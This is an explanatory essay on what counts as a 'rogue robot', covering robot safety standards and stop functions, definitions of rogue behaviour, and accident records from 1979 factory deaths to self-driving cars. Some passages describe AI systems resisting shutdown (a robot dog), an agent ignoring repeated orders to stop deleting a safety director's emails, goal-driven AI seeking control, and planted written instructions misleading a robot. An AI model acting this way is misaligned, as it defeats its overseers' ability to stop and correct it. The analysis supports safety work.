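# Rogue robots: what counts as one, and whether embodied AI is a present or future threat

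## What a robot is and what counts as a rogue one

In everyday speech, a rogue robot is a machine that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The most familiar examples come from fiction, but people also use the phrase for factory arms that injure workers, household machines that a stranger has taken over, and AI-driven robots that carry on after someone has told them to stop. These cases have little in common beyond a moving machine and an unwelcome result, and some would not count as rogue under a stricter definition. Whether rogue robots are a serious danger, now or later, therefore depends a good deal on what the term covers, as well as on how robots work and what normally keeps them under control.

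### What makes a machine a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot in its 2021 standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373) as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means that electric motors, hydraulics or compressed air move it. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. It sets no minimum degree of autonomy, so there is no sharp line between robots and other machines. Factory arms, robotaxis, drones that hold their own course and robot vacuum cleaners all meet the definition, but a chatbot does not because it has no moving parts to control.

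Remote-controlled machines are borderline cases. ISO classes a teleoperated manipulator, an arm that a person steers from a distance, as a "robotic device" that lacks some characteristics of a robot. But in a draft of the next edition, ISO (2025) defines teleoperation as the real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site, and notes that a mobile robot can have the means for remote control as well as autonomous operation. A humanoid that keeps its own balance while a person chooses its movements has at least some autonomy, so it seems reasonable to treat it as a robot. Still, the more of the motion the person supplied, the less we can learn about the machine from a bad outcome.

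### Sensing, planning and acting

Robots work in a loop that repeats many times a second. In a wheeled robot that carries boxes around a warehouse, for example, internal sensors such as wheel encoders and gyroscopes measure the movement of the robot's own parts, while cameras, distance sensors and touch sensors measure its surroundings. The control system uses both sets of measurements to estimate where the robot is on its map and what obstacles are nearby. Task planning then breaks the job into subtasks (drive to the shelf, lift the box, drive to the door), and trajectory planning turns each subtask into a timed path for the wheels or joints. The actuators carry out a small piece of that motion, the sensors measure the result, and the control system makes a new estimate.

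Errors can enter at each stage. A dirty lens can hide a person from the cameras. A route planned from the robot's map can be blocked because somebody has moved a pallet since the robot last passed. A worn gearbox can leave an arm slightly off its commanded position. The robot acts on an estimate of its surroundings, and the accuracy of that estimate varies with lighting, clutter and people walking through.

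A robot arm can make a sudden and violent movement even when it is working properly and running a correct program. Near certain arrangements of the arm's joints, called singularities, one joint may have to turn extremely fast to keep the hand moving at a steady pace. ISO warns in its draft that an operator may not expect these speeds.

### Fixed programs and robot foundation models

A person decides in advance what a classical industrial robot will do. ISO calls the resulting plan a task program, meaning a set of instructions for motion and auxiliary functions that defines one specific intended task. Before production starts, a technician can run the program and trace the tool's full path. The robot repeats that path each time, so the technician knows where the arm will go and can put barriers around that space.

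A robot foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot actions. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct version, the vision-language-action model, as one that treats control as next-token prediction. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small unit of data such as a word or part of one. A vision-language-action model does the same with a sequence that mixes images, words and motor commands, so some of the predicted tokens encode small movements of the robot's arm. Other designs use the model only for task planning and leave the joints to conventional controllers. In both designs, nobody has written down the sequence of movements beforehand.

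Perlo and colleagues describe embodied AI (AI that perceives and acts on the physical world through a machine body) as a combination of classical robots, which have little capacity to reason about new situations, and software agents, which have some of that capacity but no body. They also concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term for an evolution of traditional robotics. This matters because companies have reasons to describe ordinary automation as something newer.

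The AI safety researcher Fazl Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that industrial safety rested on mapping an arm's path and bounding the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire, and that nobody can build a cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time. That seems overstated. A steel fence stops an arm whatever software drives it, and Barez himself recommends physical limits that do not depend on the AI being right: zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and an emergency brake. But when a foundation model controls the robot, checking its path one day gives only weak evidence about the path it will take the next. This matters most in kitchens and hospital wards, where fences would defeat the purpose of having the robot.

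A second difference is that what counts as "safe" depends on context. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab, the researcher Pappas points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine and pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Barez uses nearly the same example and adds that the tilt of the kettle and the flow of the water can be identical in both cases. A filter that checks only the requested movement therefore cannot distinguish them. To do that, the control system has to recognise the hand and apply what it has learned about hot water, in a room that its designers never saw.

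### The layers that keep a robot within bounds

Factories seldom rely on a robot's task software alone to keep people safe. The simplest extra layer is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Inside the fence, engineers reduce the volume the robot can reach. ISO's draft vocabulary defines the maximum space as everything that the moving parts, the tool and the workpiece could sweep through. Limiting devices such as mechanical stops reduce this to a restricted space, and the task program uses only part of that. For a mobile robot, the limit may be a marker on the floor or a line in its internal map. A line in a map is a weaker barrier than steel because a robot that has misjudged its own position will stop in the wrong place.

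Where people and robots share a space, speed and distance monitoring can replace a fence. *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, explains that sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows as that distance shrinks and stops when it falls below a minimum. The minimum must cover the distance that both the person and the robot travel before the robot comes to rest. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake at a constant rate. The person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds, while the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres during it. The system must therefore trigger the stop when the gap is still at least 0.89 metres, plus a margin for sensor error and an outstretched hand. A faster or heavier arm needs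 more room, which is one reason why low speed is itself a safety measure. ISO's draft sets the reduced-speed limit for manipulators at 250 millimetres per second.

Power and force limiting allows for contact but keeps it weak enough that injury is unlikely. Engineers cap the arm's force and speed, round its edges, or fit sensors that detect a touch. The latest edition of ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, includes a method for measuring the maximum force that certain low-force arms can exert (ISO, 2025). It does not use the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. This reasoning is sound, because an arm that gives a harmless nudge while holding a sponge can do serious damage at the same speed while holding a knife.

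A normal stop ends the robot's job in the ordinary way, and an emergency stop happens when a person hits the red button. Safeguards trigger a protective stop when, for example, someone steps through a light curtain or a scanner detects a leg. The robot halts but keeps its place in the program so that it can restart. Protective stops are useful because the circuit that triggers them works even when the task software is wrong or not running properly. It works just as well when a foundation model has chosen a bad action as when a programmer has made a typing error.

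These layers are mature, but they cover a narrow setting. ISO 10218 assumes a workplace where the employer keeps the public out and the people near the robot are working adults. Its scope excludes military, law-enforcement, airborne and medical robots, as well as service robots and consumer products that the public can reach (ISO, 2025). Other standards cover some of those machines, but most of what people picture when they hear "rogue robot" lies outside the rules that have made factory arms predictable.

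### Machines that cannot simply stop

Cutting the power makes a bolted-down arm safe in most situations, because its brakes hold it in place. But an arm that has pinned somebody against a table will still be pinning them after it stops, so ISO 10218-1 has provisions for moving a robot whose drives are off.

A multirotor drone's rotors hold it in the air, and if they stop, it falls on whatever is below. The closest it can come to stopping safely is to hover or make a controlled landing, and both require battery charge, working sensors and software that can still fly it.

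Walking robots have the same difficulty on the ground. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. Two-legged robots stay upright by constantly correcting their balance, and after a catastrophic failure one is likely to topple or slump onto anything underneath, including a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, notes that cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe but can make a humanoid fall, and the fall may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop.

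Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller explain why this is difficult for a humanoid in mid-stride. It may have to take another step, swing an arm or recoil to come to rest without falling, and any of these motions could hit someone. The protective stop also loses some of the independence it has on a bolted arm, where the safety circuit can cut the motors regardless of the task software. A walking robot needs sensing, an internal model of its body, motion planning and control to stop safely, and these make up much of the machinery that may have failed in the first place.

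Engineers also cannot yet show how well such a stop works. They normally rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. Prather and Keller report that the most important functions on industrial robots have to reach performance level d, which means a probability between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. This rating suits random failures of relays and circuits. But whether a humanoid recovers its balance depends on the floor, the load it carries and the push it has just received, and at the time of the report there was no standard test method for this. ISO is developing a standard, now a committee draft (ISO/CD 25785-1), for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It excludes flying robots, robots outside industrial settings, and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a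 human operator.

### Three tests for going rogue

All the layers described above enforce a robot's intended bounds, which are the limits that the maker, the operator or the law has set on where it moves, how much force it uses and for what purpose it acts. People who call a robot rogue usually apply one of three tests: whether it did harm, whether it crossed its intended bounds, or whether it pursued a goal and persisted when someone tried to correct it.

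The harm test has the advantage that injuries are easy to observe and are what most people care about. But it counts as rogue some machines that did exactly what their users wanted, such as a weapon that hits its target or a surgical robot that leaves the scar its surgeon planned. It also misses events that should alarm people even though nobody got hurt. A delivery robot that ignores every command for ten minutes but happens to meet no one has done no harm, yet it should be investigated before it injures someone.

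The bounds test classes the runaway delivery robot as rogue but not the surgical robot. Its results depend on how well the limits are set. If they are tight, trivial events count, such as a vacuum cleaner crossing the edge of its permitted zone by a few inches. If they are badly drawn, a robot arm can crush a person nobody expected to be there and still not count as rogue, because it stayed inside its restricted space and at its permitted speed. A machine with no stated limits on its purpose could do almost anything and remain within bounds.

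The persistence test comes closest to the fictional image. A machine meets it if its behaviour is directed at some outcome and adapts when a person tries to stop or redirect it. Many ordinary robots are designed to do this. A humanoid will push back when shoved, to stay upright, and ISO's draft vocabulary describes a semi-autonomous mode in which the robot's program can override a person's manual input, for instance to avoid a collision. The persistence test therefore makes sense only in combination with the bounds test. It also excludes all incidents caused by broken parts or hijacking, however many people they injure.

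Persistence is also hard to identify in practice, because observers cannot see a machine's goal directly. A robot that keeps moving after a stop command may have a control system that works around the command, or it may have a dead radio. An investigator needs to see more than one failure to stop to tell which. If the robot finds different ways to continue when people try different ways of halting it, that is stronger evidence of a goal. A fault is the better explanation if it just repeats the same motion until the battery runs out.

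A robot is rogue in the broad sense when it acts outside its intended bounds, whatever the cause. It is rogue in the narrow sense when it does so in pursuit of a goal and persists despite correction. Evidence about broken machines is of little use in judging whether any robots are rogue in the narrow sense.

### How others use the word

The most influential definition in AI safety comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His *How Rogue AIs may Arise* calls an AI system potentially rogue if it is autonomous and could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. This definition differs from the tests above in three ways. It covers what a system could do, even if nothing has happened yet. It requires far greater potential harm, so a machine that can kill one person at a time does not qualify. It also does not require the system to exceed any bounds. In Bengio's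 simplest scenario, a person with genocidal aims builds such a system on purpose, and the AI would be rogue even though it did exactly what its maker wanted.

Bengio then defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets and tries to achieve its own goals, possibly as subgoals of goals that humans gave it. He considers goal-driven systems the most likely rogue AIs. Such a system could endanger people without malice. To carry out an instruction, it works out intermediate steps, and a step such as gaining more control over its surroundings may be useful for nearly any instruction and dangerous to people in the way. No ordinary robot is rogue by his definition, and the worst rogue AI might not be a robot, since Bengio describes how an AI without a body could do great damage by manipulating people.

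Journalists in 2026 have used a much looser definition, mostly for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Week, an Indian news magazine, described a rogue agent as one that has gone outside its intended boundaries, through a bug or a gap in its safety training, and started using its tools for something its creators never approved. This is close to the bounds test. It doesn't require injury or persistence, and because it includes bugs as a possible cause, it groups ordinary software defects with systems that have aims of their own.

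Other definitions require more, and much of the public disagreement is about what else to require. In the opinion piece *Rogue AI is already here*, David Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who leads a campaign against superintelligence, cites an agent that began deleting the emails of a safety director at Meta and ignored her repeated instructions to stop. He considers this kind of disobedience enough to call an AI rogue. Poltorak covers the same episode in *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave*, but writes that the agent only came close to deleting the emails. She quotes Aanjhan Ranganathan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who says AI "hasn't gone rogue" because it "is not being malicious". He attributes such incidents to confusion, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one stream of text and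 can mistake the material for instructions.

Krueger and Ranganathan could agree on every fact about the emails and still disagree about the word "rogue". Malice seems the wrong thing to require, because nobody knows how to measure it in a machine, and a robot that works around its off switch to finish a delivery is dangerous without any ill will. But Ranganathan's explanation weakens the case for inferring a goal from a single ignored command. An agent that lost track of an instruction and one that acted to defeat it may look the same in a brief news report, but they call for quite different precautions.

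Safety engineers avoid the word "rogue" and sort events by how the hazard arose. The central category is faults, in which a component breaks or software contains an error. Functional safety methods aim to detect the failure or limit its effects. Another category is misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which might include overloading a robot or walking too close to it. The ISO draft for self-balancing robots covers hazards from both intended use and this kind of misuse. Deliberate attacks do not fit well under foreseeable misuse, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds cybersecurity requirements where they are relevant to the safety of industrial robots.

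The most relevant category for AI-driven machines is harm without any fault in the machine. Prather and Keller take it from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a robot's camera and software can both work correctly and still fail to recognise a person lying on the floor. A failure rate per hour doesn't capture this kind of harm, because no part has failed. Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need this kind of analysis too, and that it is still uncommon in robotics.

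These engineering categories are useful because nobody has to decide what a machine wanted, but for the same reason they can miss an important distinction. A model that fails to recognize a person and a model whose objective gives it a reason to push past that person could both be classed as functional insufficiencies. The distinction hardly arises for a robot arm bolted in place, but it matters for a machine that plans around obstacles, because the machine may treat an operator's stop command as another obstacle.

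### Four causes

A robot can act out of bounds for at least four kinds of reason. It may have a fault, meaning a broken component, an error in the code or a missing safeguard. A person may misuse it, make a mistake at the controls or take it over from its owner. Even when nothing is broken and nobody means harm, the model controlling the robot may misread the scene or the request. Finally, the system may pursue a goal that its makers did not intend to give it, even if it reads the scene accurately.

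Research often groups some of these together. Perlo and colleagues divide physical risks into purposeful and accidental harm, and they count hardware malfunction, misspecified goals, poor understanding of meaning and misaligned behaviour as accidents. This division is useful to a policymaker who wants to know whether a criminal was involved, but less so to someone who wants to know whether an off switch will work, because it groups the most tractable cases with the least tractable. In one of their examples, a humanoid puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide. As far as the example shows, that robot would stop if told to, but a system acting on an unwanted goal might not.

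The other example is harder to classify. A swarm of robots gets stuck in a physical logjam and runs over people while trying to get free. The robots are pursuing a goal with bad results, but their makers would endorse that goal. The failure is that the robots don't notice the people nearby or don't give weight to them. Misjudgement seems the better label unless the robots also keep going after an operator orders them to halt.

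Causes can also combine. A thief may get into a robot through a software fault. An attacker may place a written instruction where a robot's camera will see it, in which case the harm comes from both the person's intention and the model's misjudgement. In such cases it is probably best to name the human first, because nothing would have happened without the attacker, and then record the weakness that let the attack succeed. The remedies are better components and testing for faults, access controls for hijacking, and independent limits on force and distance for misjudgement. Those limits also help against an unwanted goal, provided the robot cannot get round them. How far it can do so depends on its abilities, a question that hardly comes up with the other causes.

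### Whose intent sets the bounds

The phrase "intended bounds" has so far left open whose intentions count. Makers, owners and bystanders often want different things. If a maker forbids customers to mount weapons on its robot and an owner does it anyway, the robot behaves as the owner intends but outside the maker's limits. A hijacked household robot does what the hijacker intends, so it could never be out of bounds if the intentions of whoever controls it were enough.

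Controlling a robot does not in itself give someone authority over it. The maker has authority through the design and the conditions of sale, and the owner has it through ownership, but the law overrides both. An intruder has none. A security robot that ignores a burglar's order to shut down is doing its job, so resisting correction counts against a robot only when the person giving the order is entitled to give it.

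Bystanders are a harder case because a robot may hurt them even though they neither bought it nor agreed to its use. Standards give them some protection by setting limits on their behalf. Prather and Keller describe a technical report on robots in public places, ISO 4448-1, which introduces a "shy distance", the minimum gap a robot should try to keep from people who are inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained. A pavement robot that brushes past a pedestrian may violate that limit even if it is doing what its maker and owner want. A robot about to hit someone should obviously obey a bystander who shouts "stop", but it is less clear whether robots should obey that command in other situations. A robot that froze at every stranger's word would be easy to disable, and a walking one might fall over.

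After an injury, the same disagreement becomes a dispute over blame. Barez writes that the blame could fall on the user who gave the command, the company that built the body or the firm that trained the model, and he notes that product liability, warranty and consumer protection law have not been tested on such cases. A single robot can easily involve all three parties, and each may have a different account of what it was supposed to do. Anyone who claims that a robot crossed its bounds should therefore specify who set them.

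### Six cases

The table below applies the three tests to six kinds of incident. The cause listed for each is the most likely one given the description, but the details of a real case could change that judgment.

| Case | Harm? | Intended bounds crossed? | Goal pursued against correction? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arm following its program crushes a worker | Yes | In part: the arm keeps to its path, but nobody intended it to press on a person | No | Fault in the safeguards, or human error |
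| A gun fires through a malfunction | Yes | Yes | No | Fault |
| A stranger takes over a vacuum cleaner | Perhaps none to the body | Yes: the owner's and the maker's | No | Hijacking |
| A teleoperated humanoid kicks a child | Yes | Yes: the law's, and the operator's too if the kick was a mistake | No | Human error or misuse |
| A robot dog resists shutdown | No | Yes | Apparently | Unwanted goal, or misjudgement of which instruction takes priority |
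| A weapon kills the people its users set it to kill | Yes | Not its users'; perhaps the law's | No | Intended use |

No case passes all three tests. Only the robot dog appears to meet the narrow sense of rogue, and it hurt nobody. Every case with victims can be explained without the machine having a goal of its own. These cases illustrate how the definitions differ and are not a sample, so they can't show how often robots go rogue.

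The case of the crushed worker is the hardest to classify. The arm stayed within bounds in where it moved but went far outside them in the force it applied to a human body, although its program contained no reference to a human body. Calling the arm rogue in the broad sense is defensible, provided one adds that the defect lay in the arrangements around it. The weapon may be the deadliest machine in the table, yet it stays entirely within its users' bounds. Anyone who worries about what robots might do to people has reason to worry about it, but the worry concerns the people who give the orders, and a better off switch would not help.

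The robot dog's entry is worded with "apparently" because shutdown resistance can have an ordinary explanation. A model told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown may prioritize the wrong instruction. Whether the resistance amounts to a goal depends on how the machine behaves when its operators make the order to stop clearer or move the shutdown switch.

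## Accident reports, from factory arms to humanoids

Real accidents are harder to classify than the cases in that table. The facts usually come from people who arrived afterwards, some of whom had a stake in a lawsuit. Investigators need to establish what the machine was doing when it hit someone, and which safeguard was missing, bypassed or broken, before they can sensibly ask whether the cause was a fault, a human error, a model's misjudgement or a goal of the machine's own. Robots killed factory workers in the United States and Japan before either country had finished a robot safety standard.

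### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee, is the first person known to have died in an accident with a robot. He was one of three operators of an automated parts store at a casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms moved castings in and out of racks five storeys high. According to *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), a Michigan Court of Appeals ruling in a dispute about who should pay, Williams entered the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The court dates this to 26 January 1979, while most other accounts give 25 January.

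Accounts differ on why Williams was in the racks. The family's attorneys said the robot was working too slowly, so somebody asked him to climb in and fetch parts by hand, according to a Knight-Ridder report on the 1983 trial that Levine copied to an online newsgroup. The machine ran silently and kept operating for about 30 minutes while he lay dead, until colleagues noticed he was missing. The family also claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

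Litton, whose division built the system, blamed Ford. It alleged that Ford had broken its promises to train its operators properly and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. A lockout cuts a machine's power and keeps it off while someone is inside. The jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of warranty and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less without admitting fault, then tried to recover the money from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that claim on a point of indemnity law in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), so neither appeal court decided whether Ford had let Williams in with the power on.

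The only malfunctions anyone described were slow retrieval and wrong inventory readings, so the "malfunctioning robotic machine" that the Supreme Court's opinion says hit Williams was not necessarily out of control. The vehicle that killed him may well have been making an ordinary trip along its ordinary path. If so, the cause was a missing safeguard, since nothing detected a person in the racks or cut the power when he climbed in. The lawsuit only partly settled whether Litton should have built that safeguard or Ford should have enforced it.

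### Kenji Urada and the waiting robot

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, was killed by a robot in July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. The clearest official-side account is in Fujimori's (藤森) *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), part of a study funded by Japan's health ministry. Urada was inspecting and servicing malfunctioning equipment beside the robot when its arm made the next movement in its program and pressed into his back, fatally rupturing his organs. Fujimori groups the case with others in which a robot suddenly resumes normal operation while a worker is dealing with a problem inside its reach.

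Unhooking the fence around the robot would have disconnected the power. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) notes that Urada bypassed the fence for unknown reasons. According to press reports at the time, he jumped over it and apparently started the robot by accident, and his colleagues could not stop the machine because they did not know how it worked.

*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note published the following year by a government research institute, describes three such accidents. In the first, a worker stepped into a welding robot's work area to explain the robot to two colleagues, and an operator pressed the start button without checking for people. In the second, a worker saw a defective part on a conveyor and, because the robot was still, climbed up to remove it. He probably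 tripped a limit switch (a switch that tells the robot a part is in position), and the arm pressed him down from behind. In the third, a worker had disconnected a gear-cutting machine from its robot to adjust the machine. When he switched the link back on, the robot's arm extended fully from behind him and crushed him against the machine. This accident closely resembles Urada's death, but the note names nobody, so the match is a guess.

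All three people had approached a robot that was not moving. A robot can be motionless because someone has cut its power, it has finished its program, or it is waiting for a signal from the machine next to it. These states look identical to someone standing nearby. Kawaguchi and colleagues identify the waiting state as one of the clearest examples of an unsafe stop. The robot is still in automatic mode, and a switch or a neighbouring machine, rather than a person, will restart it. A protective stop, unlike a pause in the program, would have prevented the movement.

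Urada's death led Japan's labour ministry to add four articles on robots in 1983 to workplace safety rules that had contained nothing specific to them. The articles require employers to put a fence or equivalent protection around a running robot wherever contact could endanger workers, and generally to stop the robot before anyone cleans, repairs or adjusts it. The ministry also made special training compulsory for people who program or inspect robots. Fujimori explains that the existing machinery rules did not suit a machine whose arm could move in ways that were hard to predict.

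### The die-casting death of 1984

The best documented of the early deaths happened on 21 July 1984 at a Michigan die-casting company. A 34-year-old operator was working with a hydraulic robot that took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a quench tank and loaded them into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, reconstructs the accident from a site visit and interviews.

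A safety rail ran along part of the robot's work area, with a gate wired to an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. But the rail left gaps of 32 inches beside the die-casting machine and 19 inches beside the press. The operator either climbed over or through the rail or walked through a gap, so he did not trigger the interlock. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert to employers, adds that no other device for sensing a person was working. The operator had an air gun, and several colleagues thought he had gone in to blow scrap metal off the floor.

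The back end of the robot pinned his chest against a steel post. The robot stalled against his body but kept pressing, because its controller was still driving it to complete the programmed movement. Nobody could see the spot from the next work station, and a colleague heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers struggled with the robot's teach pendant, a handheld programming unit, then gave up and fetched one from another robot. The director of manufacturing used it to free the man, who died in hospital five days later.

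The medical examiner found no signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no damage to the bones or organs. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a report in the US public health agency's weekly bulletin, gives the cause of death as brain damage after the worker's heart and breathing had stopped. This suggests that minutes of steady pressure, rather than the initial blow, killed him. A robot that backed away on contact, or a release control that his colleagues knew how to use, might have saved him. At least one American manufacturer had already developed a system that reversed the arm when it met an unexpected obstruction.

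The operator died against a post that was meant as a safety device, to stop the robot's arm if it moved erratically. The company had bought the robot second-hand and fitted it into an existing production line. The NIOSH researchers Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) point out in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* that the post created a lethal pinch point that neither he nor the management had noticed. The pinch point was at the robot's back, and people tend to watch a robot's hand. The researchers advised companies not to use such posts at all.

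CDC called the 1984 death the first documented robot-related death in the United States, based on the information NIOSH had, but Williams had died in the same state five years earlier, and newspapers had covered the $10 million verdict in August 1983. NIOSH learned of the 1984 death because a medical examiner reported it through a voluntary scheme for product-related deaths, and perhaps nobody had reported Williams's death that way. The definition of a robot may also have mattered. Sanderson and colleagues use the industry's definition of the time, a "reprogrammable multi-functional manipulator", and people may not have considered a wheeled vehicle in a storage rack a manipulator.

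### How much to blame the worker

NIOSH concluded that the major factor in the 1984 death may have been the victim's own behaviour. Three weeks earlier, he had completed a week's training in which he was told not to enter while the robot was running, and colleagues had also warned him. The International Labour Organization similarly attributed most robot mishaps to human error and said that workers could avoid them by being more aware of the risks, according to *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times.

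This seems a fair description of the last step before each accident, but it is less helpful for deciding what to fix. The operator's colleagues had previously seen him inside the rail while the robot was running, so his employer could have expected him to do it again. After his death the company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps, which it could have done earlier.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan and found many similarities. The victims were trained and experienced, and they went in to fix something they thought was wrong. They disregarded or overrode a safety measure, and the robot then hit them from behind and pushed them against other equipment. The researchers warn that five cases are very few. Some of the Japanese deaths are probably also among the accidents that Kawaguchi and colleagues describe, since both lists include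 a worker who climbed onto a conveyor to remove a defective part. Still, if experienced people at several factories make much the same mistake, changing the layout and the pressure to keep production going seems more promising than trying to change workers' attitudes. Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that the larger a production line is, the less willing workers are to use the emergency stop.

The emphasis on human error also leaves out robots that moved wrongly. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a survey of 18 near misses in which robot faults and human causes each accounted for about half. They also list problems at a Japanese car factory. During a training session, one robot swung in a direction nobody had commanded. Another's arm shot upwards when someone switched off the hydraulic pressure. A third started moving as soon as the power came on, although the conditions for starting had not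 been met. The factory had more than ten such unexpected movements a year, mostly from faulty valves, position sensors and circuit boards, along with operators' mistakes.

These were rogue robots by the bounds test, and they were not rare. Robots of that period broke down often. In a 1981 survey by a Japanese engineering magazine, about three-quarters of the answers put the average time between failures at under 1,000 hours, and more than a quarter at under 100. These figures are a poor guide to modern arms, but they show why fences and independent power cut-offs became standard safeguards.

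### Later factory deaths

For decades, robot accidents continued to involve people who had gone in to fix something. In *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents in Japan most often happened when workers entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. In normal production, nobody needs to be near the robot, and the fence keeps workers safe. Repairs bring people inside the fence, often with the power on because the fault only shows when the machine is running.

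Wanda Holbrook's death in 2015 fits part of this pattern. She was inspecting a malfunctioning section of machinery at a Michigan plant when a different robot struck her in the head. Khoury, in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, summarises the lawsuit her widower brought against the companies that made and installed the equipment. The suit alleges that this robot should not have been able to reach her, and that the accident itself proves a design defect and failed safety systems.

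If the allegation is right, the robot that killed Holbrook left its own space and entered hers, whereas Williams, Urada and the die-casting operator went into a space where a robot was supposed to move. That would make Holbrook's robot rogue in the broad sense, with a fault as the cause. But the allegation is a claimant's case against a manufacturer, not an investigator's finding. A robot can turn up in the wrong place because a barrier or interlock failed, because the designers never provided one, or because someone switched it off, and a different company would be to blame in each case.

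Public evidence about deaths involving robots can be thin. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 242* (Incident 242) describes the death of a worker at a car-parts plant in Chakan, India, in February 2021. A robot came down on him, reportedly because of a sensor fault. The entry relies on a single report and gives no official finding.

In November 2023 a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed to death a technician who had come to check its sensor. News reports around the world said it had mistaken him for a box of peppers. That would be a misjudgement, which none of the other factory deaths involved, but the robot may not have been able to tell a man from a box. A simple sensor triggers the gripper whenever something blocks its beam, without identifying the object. If the robot had that kind of sensor, it is more accurate to say that it could not recognise people, and that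 the failure lay in letting someone stand there with the power on.

### An anti-aircraft gun

The deadliest malfunction among these cases occurred in October 2007, when an automated twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun fired on the soldiers around it during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa. Nine died and more than a dozen were wounded. Early commentators speculated about a software error, partly because the gun could be aimed by computer. After a military inquiry, the defence minister attributed the accident to an undetected mechanical failure.

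On that finding, a fault caused the gun to act plainly out of bounds. There is no sign that any software selected the soldiers as targets. The case is still relevant to more autonomous machines because a burst from such a gun lasts a fraction of a second, which is too short for anyone to reach an off switch. Only safeguards set up beforehand could have helped, such as a mechanical block on where the barrels could point or a rule keeping people out of the possible line of fire.

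### Two cars with good records

Self-driving cars log what their software detects and decides, which gives investigators a great advantage over those who investigated the factory deaths. Investigators have reconstructed two cases in detail, and in both, the car's perception failed in a way that a faulty valve or relay could not explain.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the car's path. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians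 crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms, and was relying on the driver to step in. The driver was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

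The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Of the four causes, misjudgement and human error both apply, and a missing safeguard made them fatal. One can object to the NTSB's ordering for the same reason as in the die-casting case. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber relied on the driver's attention as the main protection against a known weakness in the software.

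The other case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned a law firm to investigate, and an engineering consultancy analysed the car's data. According to the engineers, the software had wrongly classified the event as a side collision and had lost track of where the woman was. The car therefore pulled over with her underneath it, a manoeuvre that makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the lane for other traffic. As with the steel post in Michigan, a measure meant to reduce danger did the harm. The car had no fault in the ordinary sense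 and nobody was misusing it, so this is one of the clearest cases of misjudgement in accident records.

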